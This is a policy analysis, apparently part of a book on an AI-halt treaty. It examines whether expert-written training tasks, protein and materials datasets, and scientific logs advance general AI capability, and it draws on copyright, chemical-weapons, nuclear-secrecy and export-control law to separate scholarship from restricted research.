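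Surge AI's experiment was smaller and cleaner. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert criteria that tested whether a reply followed complicated instructions. On prompts held back from training, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. A model about sixty times larger, without this training, met 73.9 percent. The trained model's scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points, and the biggest gains were in long conversations, which the training prompts did not include. This was one training run, and Surge AI sells such data.

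None of these studies compares expert tasks with the same amount of practice on cheaper ones. That comparison matters under a halt because developers could still have existing models write tasks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) comes closer to making it. Training on human-written rubrics beat training on a judge's overall score on every benchmark, and beat model-written rubrics on seven of nine measures. The best results came from human rubrics with extra criteria that a model added during training. *AgentMercury* (2026) uses a model instead of experts to build simulated business environments. Practice in them improved results in seven of eight domains of unseen office work. Experts seem to add something that models can't yet supply, but banning expert work would remove only part of the gain.

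### Why token counts mislead

If the instruction, rubric and reference answer for each task total 2,000 words, which is probably a high estimate, Mercor's 1,928 tasks contain about 5 million tokens, not counting the simulated files. Harvard's collection is more than 40,000 times larger. Under the formula for displaced text in pre-training, the tasks' compute multiplier would be too close to 1 for any experiment to detect the difference, yet the tasks raised a large model's score by 11 points.

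The formula fails because it assumes that a model learns by predicting each token of the new material. In reinforcement learning, the model learns mainly from its own attempts, and the expert's text is used only to score them. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, estimates that a developer may soon have a model attempt a task 64 times in each of five training runs, with each attempt up to 500,000 tokens long. A page or two written by a lawyer would then guide training on up to 160 million tokens. Mechanize puts the compute at about $2,400 per task, more than the price of most tasks.

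A more useful measure of such a dataset is the number of distinct tasks that a given model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. An official could ask an evaluator to run the intended model 64 times on each task in a random sample and count the tasks with mixed results. This would not give a compute multiplier, but it would take little compute and show whether the model could still learn from the material.

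Much of this training would also fall outside the compute rules. Mercor's larger model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, and it made 16 attempts at each task, each at most about 128,000 tokens long. If generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, one pass through all the tasks takes at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount at which the November agreement requires a developer to report its training data.

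### How strong the case for restriction is

If a treaty were to restrict any form of data collection, paying experts to write and grade training material would be the first candidate. People read scanned books, and descendants may want to hear recorded interviews, but hardly anyone has a use for several thousand rubrics on tax memos except to train or test a model. Developers order this material to make general-purpose models better at paid work, and the experiments suggest that the improvement spreads to fields for which they bought no material. The suppliers are also easier to find than libraries or second-hand booksellers, since a few companies hold large contracts with a few customers.

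The main difficulty is that the same experts produce the same kinds of file for purposes that hardly anyone would want to stop. Radiologists mark tumours on scans, linguists label the grammar of sentences in endangered languages, and hospitals pay physicians to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Benchmarks also look just like training material. HealthBench, which Mehta and colleagues describe, pairs 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. It is meant to measure how well models handle medical questions, but *Rubricon* (2026) also used it for post-training experiments. Price doesn't prove the purpose either, though Mechanize reports that developers pay more per task for tests than for training environments, because researchers need fewer test tasks and want them cleaner.

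Safety training depends on this labour too. A developer that wants a model to refuse requests for help with weapons needs people to write such requests and judge the refusals. The book's treaty lets member states fund safety research, including research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but its Article VIII has no exemption for the data such research needs. A ban on paying experts to grade replies would therefore stop some of the work that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

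According to 茄子, Mercor expects companies that build general-purpose models to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from startups and large firms that want models for their own business. Foody writes that both kinds of customer draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training systems. A rule aimed at data companies would therefore cover work on a bank's internal software as well as work on frontier models. Classifying each contract by the model it will train makes more sense, as the narrow wording does.

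### Three contracts

In the first contract, a data company agrees to supply 2,000 legal tasks with rubrics to the developer of a general-purpose model. The broad wording almost certainly restricts this, since any gain is enough and Mercor's results make it hard to argue that the tasks would produce none.

Under the narrow wording, a claim by the company that legal work is a specific application would be unconvincing, because the material trains a general model and a similar set of tasks improved answers about medicine. The official must then decide whether the gain is significant. An increase of six to eight points on tests of professional work, with no change on academic exams and a final score far below the frontier, is fairly weak evidence that it is. A single contract of this size should probably go ahead. But the developer could sign fifty such contracts, one for each profession, and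 Foody and colleagues saw nearly linear gains as training went on. The official should therefore add up everything the same developer has bought, including from other suppliers, and judge the total. If the developer also plans to keep each training run just below 10^22 FLOP, the clause on evading the compute thresholds becomes relevant too.

In the second contract, radiologists outline tumours on 10,000 scans for a diagnostic tool that learns only to mark tumours in images. An official should approve the contract under either wording. The narrow wording exempts medical diagnosis. The broad wording, read literally, could cover the contract because better outlines improve a model's capabilities. However, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives image recognition as an example of an obviously safe system that the definition of AI should not cover, and the tool is nowhere near the frontier.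 If the hospital later sold the outlines to the developer of a general model that reads images, the official would have to assess the sale in the same way as the contract for legal tasks.

In the third contract, a government evaluator pays scientists to write 500 questions with rubrics, to test whether a new model has passed some agreed limit. The files could look identical to those in the first contract. Neither wording restricts them while they serve only as a test, because nobody's training method improves. The contract has to ensure that they are used only as a test, so the evaluator should buy exclusive rights, even at four or five times the price. Otherwise the supplier may sell the questions to developers as practice. The markets for tests and training material are close. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network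 of experts that builds its benchmark, and explains that the company keeps the benchmark's full task set private so that nobody can train on it.

The evaluator should also report overall scores to the developer and keep the rubrics to itself. A pass mark reveals little, but a list of failed criteria shows the developer which skills to train next. Foody describes test results as a way to decide where more training would help. Under the broad wording, such detailed feedback might count as making AI development more efficient.

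## Scientific datasets such as protein structures and materials

Expert-written tasks train general-purpose models, which also improve in fields the tasks don't cover. Scientific measurements usually train specialized models that take in a protein or a crystal and return coordinates or energies. The narrow wording exempts such work if it does not advance general capability, so an official has to find out whether the data helps a model outside the data's field.

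### From crystals to AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. To find that shape, a structural biologist usually grows a crystal of the protein, passes X-rays through it and works out the positions of the atoms from the way the rays scatter. This can take months or years for a single protein. Since 1971 biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive.

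Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 132,000 of these structures. The network receives a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses such clues to predict the position of each atom. The training program then compares the prediction with the measured structure and adjusts the parameters. In 2020 AlphaFold2 entered CASP14, a competition in which teams predict structures that biologists have measured but not yet published. It scored nearly 90 out of 100, roughly the accuracy of X-ray crystallography, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023).

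The archive supplied only about a quarter of the training examples. For the rest, DeepMind used an earlier version of the network to predict structures that nobody had measured, and trained on the most reliable predictions. This technique, self-distillation, is a form of data generation, but it would not have worked without the measured structures. Probably few of the biologists who deposited structures in the 1980s expected anyone to train a neural network on them.

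### How many structures a model needs

DeepMind published AlphaFold2 without its training code. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt that code and trained a new copy of the model from scratch. They measured accuracy with lDDT, which compares distances within the predicted structure with the same distances in the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match. Their copy scored 0.911 and the original 0.913.

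They then retrained the network on parts of the archive. In some experiments they drew proteins at random, and in others they left out whole families of shapes and tested the model on those shapes.

| Structures used for training | Number of protein chains | Accuracy (lDDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | Over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Only proteins made mostly of helices | 15,400 | Over 0.7 |
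| Only proteins made mostly of flat sheets | 21,100 | Over 0.7 |
| Only 5 percent of the known fold types | 2,000 | Nearly 0.6 |

These scores are lower than 0.911 because the runs were much shorter. Accuracy fell gradually as the random samples shrank to 5,000, 2,500 and 2,000 chains. The scores in the last three rows come from tests on different proteins, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

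Removing 92 percent of the structures lowered the score by about 0.02. Trained on only 1,000 chains, the network still slightly beat the first AlphaFold, which trained on more than 100,000 chains and had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 competition. The two tests used different proteins, but the comparison suggests that the new network design improved accuracy about as much as a hundredfold increase in structures would have. However, the small runs still had the advantage of related sequences from other species, which come from far larger databases. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that a model trained so briefly does not learn rarer structural features.

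The variety of the structures mattered more than their number. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review of such models, describes a related experiment in which Bryant and Noé removed proteins' alternative shapes from an archive and retrained the AlphaFold2 design on the rest. The review reports that the retrained model predicted 57 percent of the missing shapes correctly but consistently failed on proteins that switch between two very different folds.

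Another 10,000 ordinary structures would therefore improve structure prediction little, but measurements of scarce kinds of molecules, such as RNA, could help much more. The archive contained only 1,664 structures of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions from DNA, when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote their paper.

Compute limits would hardly slow this kind of work. OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU hours to train but reached 90 percent of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU hours. Even if the GPUs had been H100s running at the speed the treaty drafters assume, those 1,500 hours would come to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about half the amount that requires approval.

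### Calculated materials and molecules

Materials scientists and chemists can often calculate properties they would otherwise have to measure. Density functional theory (DFT) estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the force on each atom, from how the electrons are distributed. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take about eight times as long. A neural network trained on many DFT results can predict the same energies and forces much faster.

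Meta's AI research laboratory has built two of the largest open collections of such results. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes 118 million calculations on crystals and similar solids. Earlier databases consisted mostly of materials with their atoms at or near rest, and networks trained on them predicted forces that were too weak once the atoms moved. The Meta team therefore started from a public database of about 4.5 million stable or nearly stable materials and disturbed them by shifting atoms at random, simulating materials at 1,000 and 3,000 kelvin, and distorting crystals and letting them settle again.

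Training on OMat24 improved several network designs. The Matbench Discovery benchmark tests how well a network picks out candidate materials that would be stable. It reports F1, which combines the share of stable materials the network finds with the share of its picks that are right. A small network first trained on calculations about catalysts scored 0.837. The same design first trained on OMat24 scored 0.89, and its average energy error fell from 33 to 26 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. A newer design trained on OMat24 reached 0.925 with an error of 18. When Barroso-Luque and colleagues revised their paper in May 2026, the five leading models on the benchmark had all used OMat24. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) credits the dataset with much of the recent progress in materials models.

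The networks also inherit the dataset's limits. OMat24 omits surfaces and defects, and its calculations start every magnetic material in the same magnetic arrangement, which is not always the material's actual arrangement.

The second collection, OMol25, covers molecules. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 140 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, including protein fragments, metal compounds and the liquids in batteries. Many of the protein fragments come from the Protein Data Bank. The work took 6.6 billion core-hours, about 47 per calculation, on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. Meta ran nearly all of it on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

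OMol25 is large enough that bigger networks trained on it make more accurate predictions. On molecules whose chemical formulas were absent from the training data, a network with 51 million parameters had 44 percent less error in energy than a version with 6 million, and about half the error in forces. Other developers have trained on the two collections together. *Zatom-2* (2026) describes one such model, which generates both molecules and materials.

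Calculated data is harder to classify than measured data. Under the broad wording, "data generation" is a fair description of a hundred million calculations that a company ran to train networks, but it doesn't describe X-ray crystallography well.

### Public programmes that build data for AI

Governments now fund the collection of scientific data for machine learning. In June 2025 the UK government announced OpenBind, a consortium based at Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility in Oxfordshire. Over five years it aims to measure 500,000 structures of proteins with small drug-like molecules attached, and how strongly each molecule binds. The government said this would be twenty times as much data of this kind as scientists worldwide had collected in fifty years. Given the OpenFold results, this is a sensible target, because structures of bound molecules are much scarcer than structures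 of proteins alone.

The American Genesis Mission, created by an executive order in November 2025, is broader than OpenBind. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific datasets with its supercomputers, train scientific models, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. OpenBind's data would easily qualify for the application-specific exemption, but an agent that can plan experiments in any field of science is much closer to a general-purpose system.

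The narrow wording lists "scientific discovery" as an exempt application, but a developer could describe almost any strong reasoning model as a tool for discovery. An official should therefore give that description little weight and rely on the exemption's other condition, that the work does not advance general capability.

### Scores inside and outside the field

Several groups have trained language models on scientific data, and their results bear on that condition. Microsoft's *Nature Language Model* (2025) describes NatureLM, built by further training existing language models on 143 billion tokens. Proteins made up 45 percent of the tokens, RNA 19 percent and DNA 14 percent, all written as strings of letters, while only 10 percent were ordinary text. The model could design molecules from written instructions and matched or beat specialized models on several tasks, but its developers acknowledge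 that its language skills lag behind those of leading models.

The format of the data helps to explain this. NatureLM reads a protein one amino acid at a time, from a vocabulary of 26 symbols. Learning which symbol tends to follow another teaches a model about proteins, but hardly anything about English, arithmetic or planning. NatureLM's protein, DNA and RNA strings total 112.5 billion tokens, about 6 percent of what a run at the cap can process. If a general model learns nothing from them that it can use elsewhere, the displacement formula for pre-training gives a rough compute multiplier of 0.94 on general tests for adding them, a small loss.

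Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Speaking the Language of Science* that a model of fixed size has to divide its capacity between skills, so keeping broad language ability may bring little benefit on scientific tasks. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 44.87 billion tokens of proteins, molecules, reactions and materials, and these matched or beat specialized models on a range of tasks. One pass through the data takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest model, an amount that would need no approval under the draft. But the researchers also want scientific models to share designs and training methods with general language models in future, which would make the two harder to separate.

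Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) gives the best comparison of scores. It describes a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, trained further on 6 trillion tokens of text and images and on more than 100 kinds of scientific task. The developers tested the model against two leading commercial models of the time.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
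| SciReasoner, scientific reasoning | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction, DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| SmolInstruct, small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| MatBench, properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

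The model is far ahead on specialized science and level or behind on everything else. Its general scores beat its predecessor's, rising from 83.5 to 86.6 on MMLU-Pro and from 86.0 to 93.1 on AIME 2025. But it is also four times larger and was trained differently, so nobody can attribute the gain to scientific data. The developers found that mixing scientific and general data directly could cause "negative transfer", in which one kind of data makes the model worse at the other. To prevent this, they put a different instruction before each kind of example during training.

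The clearest benefit in this work is that general capability improves performance on specialized tasks. On 21 biological tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45, against 39.24 for a specialized model trained on the same underlying data, and it scored higher on 17 of them. So an official who wants to limit general capability should worry less about the biological data than about the large general model that can make better use of it. The further training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, counting six operations per token for each of the model's 22 billion active parameters. That is eight times the draft's limit for an existing model, so this project would need an exception whatever its data contained.

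Smaller experiments also found little benefit outside the field. In one test from *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several thousand multiple-choice science questions. The best method raised the model's score on held-out science questions by 6.6 points. Training on the answers without any reasoning lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 14.6 points.

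None of these experiments is a proper ablation of the scientific data, but together they are fairly strong evidence that coordinates, energies and sequences improve a model in its field and help it little elsewhere.

### Papers, notebooks, code and experiment records

Scientific writing differs from datasets of protein structures or materials because a model learns from it in the same way as from any other text. *Intern-S1* (2025), the paper on the predecessor of Intern-S1-Pro, describes further training on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them about mathematics and the natural sciences. Much of this came from PDF documents, which the developers say contain knowledge that web pages rarely mention. General benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro include physics and chemistry questions, so a good collection of scientific papers could raise a general score without making the model better at anything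 outside science. An official should check the scores for separate subjects before concluding that the gain is general.

A laboratory notebook records what a scientist tried, why, and what went wrong, including failures that seldom reach a journal. The nearest experiment used laboratory protocols, which give step-by-step instructions for a procedure but leave out the reasoning that makes a notebook interesting. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) reports two models' scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, before and after training on a large collection of protocols. The researchers conclude that general ability survived and that some subjects improved, but the changes look more like noise than transfer from the protocols. High-school geography rose 5 points in one model and fell 2 in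 the other, and business ethics fell in both.

The evidence on code is weaker than commonly believed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared models question by question before and after further training, counting the answers they gained and lost after allowing for lucky guesses. When general models were trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics, the gains rarely extended to other subjects, and the models lost some correct answers. These models had already seen plenty of code, however, so the result is little evidence of what the first trillion tokens of code contribute.

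Training on worked reasoning had a much wider effect. Harmon and colleagues found that general models trained on examples with step-by-step answers made large gains in mathematics and logic, with little forgetting except on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some of this gain may come from drawing out what the models had already learned, but this hardly matters for an official, because the models become more capable either way.

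A log of a few thousand machine-learning training runs, with the settings, the result and the engineer's guess about why a run failed, could teach a model to do AI research. People could also read the log and improve their own training methods. These concerns are based on reasoning, since the experiments above did not test such logs. An official should treat the logs as research findings about AI and apply Article VIII to their content, even if the owner sells them as a dataset.

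| Material | What a general model could learn | Likely benefit outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic coordinates, energies, genetic sequences | Patterns in a specialized notation | Little or none |
| Scientific papers and textbooks | Facts and explanations in ordinary language | Moderate, mostly in related subjects |
| Laboratory notebooks | How scientists plan, fail and revise | Uncertain |
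| Code | Programming | Small for a model already trained on code |
| Worked reasoning | How to reach an answer in steps | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Records of AI experiments | How to train better models | Possibly large, and directly relevant to a halt |

### Narrow data that is dangerous in itself

A dataset can be dangerous without making any model more capable in general. For example, data linking a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads might help a specialized model assist someone who wanted to cause an outbreak. In early 2026, researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels, similar to the biosafety levels that set laboratory precautions. Most data would stay open. A small share, about the traits that make pathogens dangerous, would be available only to approved users, with stricter controls at each higher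 level.

Some developers already leave such data out. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants, animals and people. As a result, the model is poor at predicting those viruses' sequences. Other researchers later restored some of this ability by training the model further on related data, so exclusion works best where the data is hard to obtain.

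In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data exclusion on ordinary language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on tests of that knowledge, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. They also resisted learning the filtered material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt.

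The last two findings show why a rule about general capability misses this risk. If developers can remove the dangerous material without visibly affecting general tests, then adding it would not show up on those tests either. The narrow wording would exempt a dangerous pathogen dataset built for a specialized model, and its second paragraph would even encourage building it. The compute cap protects against this only by accident. The larger version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, took more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap, but a smaller model trained on more dangerous data could stay well below it.

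Misuse of biology therefore needs its own review by people who understand pathogens. An official applying Article VIII should refer a worrying dataset to them rather than stretch the idea of general capability to cover it. Stretching it would let officials restrict ordinary protein research on the grounds that biology is dangerous.

### A protein-structure consortium

Suppose several universities and drug companies agree to measure 200,000 structures of proteins bound to possible drugs, publish them, and train an open model that predicts how strongly a new molecule will bind. An official can approve this quickly under the narrow wording. Scher and colleagues name drug discovery among the applications they want to encourage. The evidence from NatureLM and Intern-S1-Pro gives little reason to expect the data to improve general capabilities, so an ablation would waste the agency's time.

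The usual reporting rule would still apply to the consortium's training runs, and the consortium would need a biosecurity check if its targets included proteins from dangerous pathogens. A general chatbot might later call the finished model as a tool, as it would a calculator. That would make the combined system better at drug discovery, but the chatbot itself would not have been trained on the structures.

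Under the broad wording, the measurements themselves are unrestricted on the natural reading, like a library's scans. But if the consortium trained a small model to choose which proteins to measure next, based on how much each would improve the main model, that work would be restricted, because it is data curation in the strict engineering sense and any gain is enough. An experiment like OpenFold's would also be at risk, since it shows developers how few structures they need. Without a medical exemption, the consortium would have to argue that its work is nowhere near the frontier. An official should accept that argument, preferably in a published ruling that covers all structural biology.

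### An automated materials laboratory that sells its logs

In an automated laboratory, robots mix and heat powders, instruments identify what has formed, and software chooses the next recipe. Suppose such a laboratory publishes its measurements and also licenses the software's reasoning logs to the developer of a general-purpose model. Each log records the goal of an experiment, the options considered, the reason for the choice, the result, and what the software changed in the next experiment.

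The official should rule on the measurements and the logs separately, because they are two products. The measurements belong to materials science, which the narrow wording lists as an exempt application. The logs lose the exemption once they are used to train a general model, because they contain worked reasoning, the kind of material that produced broad gains in Harmon and colleagues' comparison.

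A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day and wrote 2,000 words about each would produce about 97 million tokens a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of what a training run at the cap can process. As with expert tasks, the token count is a misleading measure of the data's value, because the laboratory would also have recorded 36,500 decisions with known outcomes. A developer could give a model the information available before each experiment, ask it to predict the result, and score the answer automatically.

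An evaluator could estimate the gain by training three copies of the intended model, one on the logs, one on the measurements alone, and one on an equal amount of already available reasoning practice, and then testing all three on subjects far from materials science, such as law and programming. If the copy trained on the logs did no better than the one trained on ordinary practice, the licence would be lawful under the narrow wording. If it did better, the official would have to decide whether the difference was significant and add it to the gains from other logs the developer had bought.

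Under the broad wording, the licence would probably count as data generation, and even a small gain would make it Restricted Research. The measurements would be safer, but a laboratory that chose its experiments to train a better network would face the same difficulty as the protein consortium.

The official should also ask who or what wrote the logs. If the planner is itself a commercial language model, training on its reasoning is partly distillation. Under the narrow wording, whether the work is restricted would still depend on the size of the gain, but only the experimental results would count as new scientific data collected by the laboratory.

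## Five tests for separating scholarship from restricted research

An official who has judged a library, a data company and a materials laboratory separately will want a general way to tell scholarship from restricted research. The drafts contain little guidance, but lawyers have faced similar problems in copyright, arms control, nuclear secrecy and export control. Depending on the field, they look at what people do, why they do it, what the resulting material contains, who receives it, or what it is likely to cause. All five tests need adapting, because none of these laws was written to slow AI.

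### Activity: is building a dataset research?

Article VIII restricts research, so someone who compiles a dataset could argue that compiling is not research. Two courts in Hamburg have considered almost the same question. In the second half of 2021 LAION, a German non-profit association, built LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. It took the web addresses and descriptions of images from an existing American dataset, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the image matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and recorded the addresses and descriptions of the remaining 5.85 billion, but not the images themselves. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency whose terms banned automated access.

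German copyright law lets research organizations copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns and correlations, if the purpose is scientific research. Kneschke argued that LAION merely promoted research and that commercial companies used its dataset. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. It ruled that research includes preparatory work aimed at later knowledge, and that giving a dataset away is non-commercial regardless of who uses it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court Landgericht of Hamburg paves the way*, the court considered only the nature of the activity, not the institution's funding. Lawyers told Law360 (2024) that the ruling did not give general permission to train AI on protected works.

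The Higher Regional Court upheld the decision in December 2025. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English text of the Federal Court of Justice's announcement, the judges described making the dataset as a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge and classed it as applied research. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that they also accepted a broader exception open to companies, because the agency had written its ban on bots in ordinary prose that software in 2021 could not interpret.

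Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, which heard the case on September 3, 2026. His lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, since each check involved one image and one description, while LAION's lawyer called the work a textbook example of data mining (Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*). The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court would have to send any open question of European law to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges seemed ready to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the date of the decision. That decision may therefore be a referral, which would leave the dispute open for some time.

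In copyright law, the label "research" helps someone compiling a dataset because it brings an exception. Under a halt, the same label would expose them to restriction. Biologists measuring protein structures and a linguist transcribing an endangered language are both following a methodical, verifiable process aimed at knowledge. A data company producing its two-thousandth tax task in a familiar format is doing something closer to manufacturing. An official who used the Hamburg definition would therefore restrict the wrong people, stopping the biologists and the linguist while letting the data company continue.

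A narrower version works better. The official checks the project plan for experiments on how to choose or create training material, such as the Norwegian comparison of newspapers with fiction. This identifies research into AI methods without restricting ordinary collection. Its weakness is that routine production is never restricted, however much it improves a model.

### Purpose: what the material is for

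The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers chemicals that have both military and peaceful uses. It defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and the substances used to make them, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine or research. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

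The convention also has three lists of chemicals, but they mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors may visit. The criterion covers everything else, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because cities use it to purify water. The convention's investigators could still condemn its use as a weapon, and in 2023 they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018. The convention also doesn't require a laboratory to declare anything if it makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals for medical or research purposes.

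An agency could adapt the rule by treating a dataset as restricted if its makers intend it to train general-purpose models, and by checking their stated purpose against the kind and amount of material. If a company said its legal tasks were for teaching law students, an official would ask why a course needed 2,000 tasks, each with a rubric written for an automated judge. The narrow wording already includes the test of purpose, since it exempts research for a specific application, but it doesn't include a check on the kind and amount of material.

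Courts can also apply a purpose test to suppliers. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Manufacturers use the chemical in ink and textile dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what Iraq would do with the chemical. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not shown that he knew of any genocidal intent. A similar rule would protect a newspaper that sold its archive without knowing about a customer's Banned project.

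Purpose is easier to police for chemicals than for data. An inspector can weigh a factory's stock of thiodiglycol and compare it with the factory's output of ink, and any thiodiglycol that goes into ink is used up. A historian and a developer can use the same corpus at the same time without using it up. Quantity is also a poor guide for data, as the expert tasks showed, so the official has to rely mostly on the type of data. Purposes can change too, as they did for the Protein Data Bank's structures and HealthBench's criteria.

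### Content: what the material contains

The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information by subject. The 1946 law created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information on these subjects is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has removed it from the category. A physicist working at home with no contact with the government could in principle create a secret that it would be a crime to share.

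The government has rarely used this power over private work. In 1997 the Department of Energy adopted regulations that required the secretary or deputy secretary to make each such decision personally and in writing, and to announce it publicly without revealing the secret. In 2001 the department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately.

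The best-known dispute began in March 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had read public sources, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked in the field. At the government's request, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article. Warren wrote that wrongly blocking it would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the law could constitutionally apply to a private writer.

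A content test would compare training data with a published list of restricted types. Based on the experiments on expert tasks and scientific data, the list might include automatically scored tasks, step-by-step reasoning, records of AI experiments, and data on what makes pathogens dangerous. Suppliers could check their own files against it, and officials would not need to guess at motives.

Restricted Data depends on a small number of facts that are hard to rediscover and easy to recognize. Even so, the government could not keep Morland's material secret once someone else had assembled it from public sources. Many corpora would be even harder to keep secret, because their value comes from selection. LAION-5B, for example, consists of the addresses and descriptions of images already on the public web. A list would also reveal which material improves models most. Because the files for testing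 medical advice can be identical to the files for training a medical chatbot, a list would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

### Recipient and openness: who gets the material

American export controls treat sharing sensitive technology with foreigners as an export, which could have made much university teaching illegal. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that protected fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The Commerce Department's regulations now exclude technology that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may read a paper in advance to protect its confidential information or patent rights, but the exclusion no longer applies if the university lets the sponsor forbid publication.

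Government contracts often carry such restrictions. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, gave graduate students from China and Iran access to technical data from an Air Force drone project he was working on. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the separate, stricter law on military exports.

An official could apply the same approach to a dataset. If the compiler publishes it for everyone, the project can proceed; otherwise, the official checks who receives it. The evidence is usually in the contract, so the test is quick and hard to evade. It also distinguishes Harvard, which released its books to anyone who accepted the licence, from Anthropic, which scanned millions of books for its own use.

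China's latest proposal follows a similar logic. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft catalogue that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models "trained with national key sensitive data", as well as AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

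Neither account lists datasets as a controlled item, and neither does the more detailed list in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Under the draft, a Chinese company could break the rule by transferring abroad the core technology of a model trained on sensitive data, even if the data never left the country. China's separate data security laws cover the export of the data itself. The public comment period ended on November 15, and until the final version takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including sales and licences.

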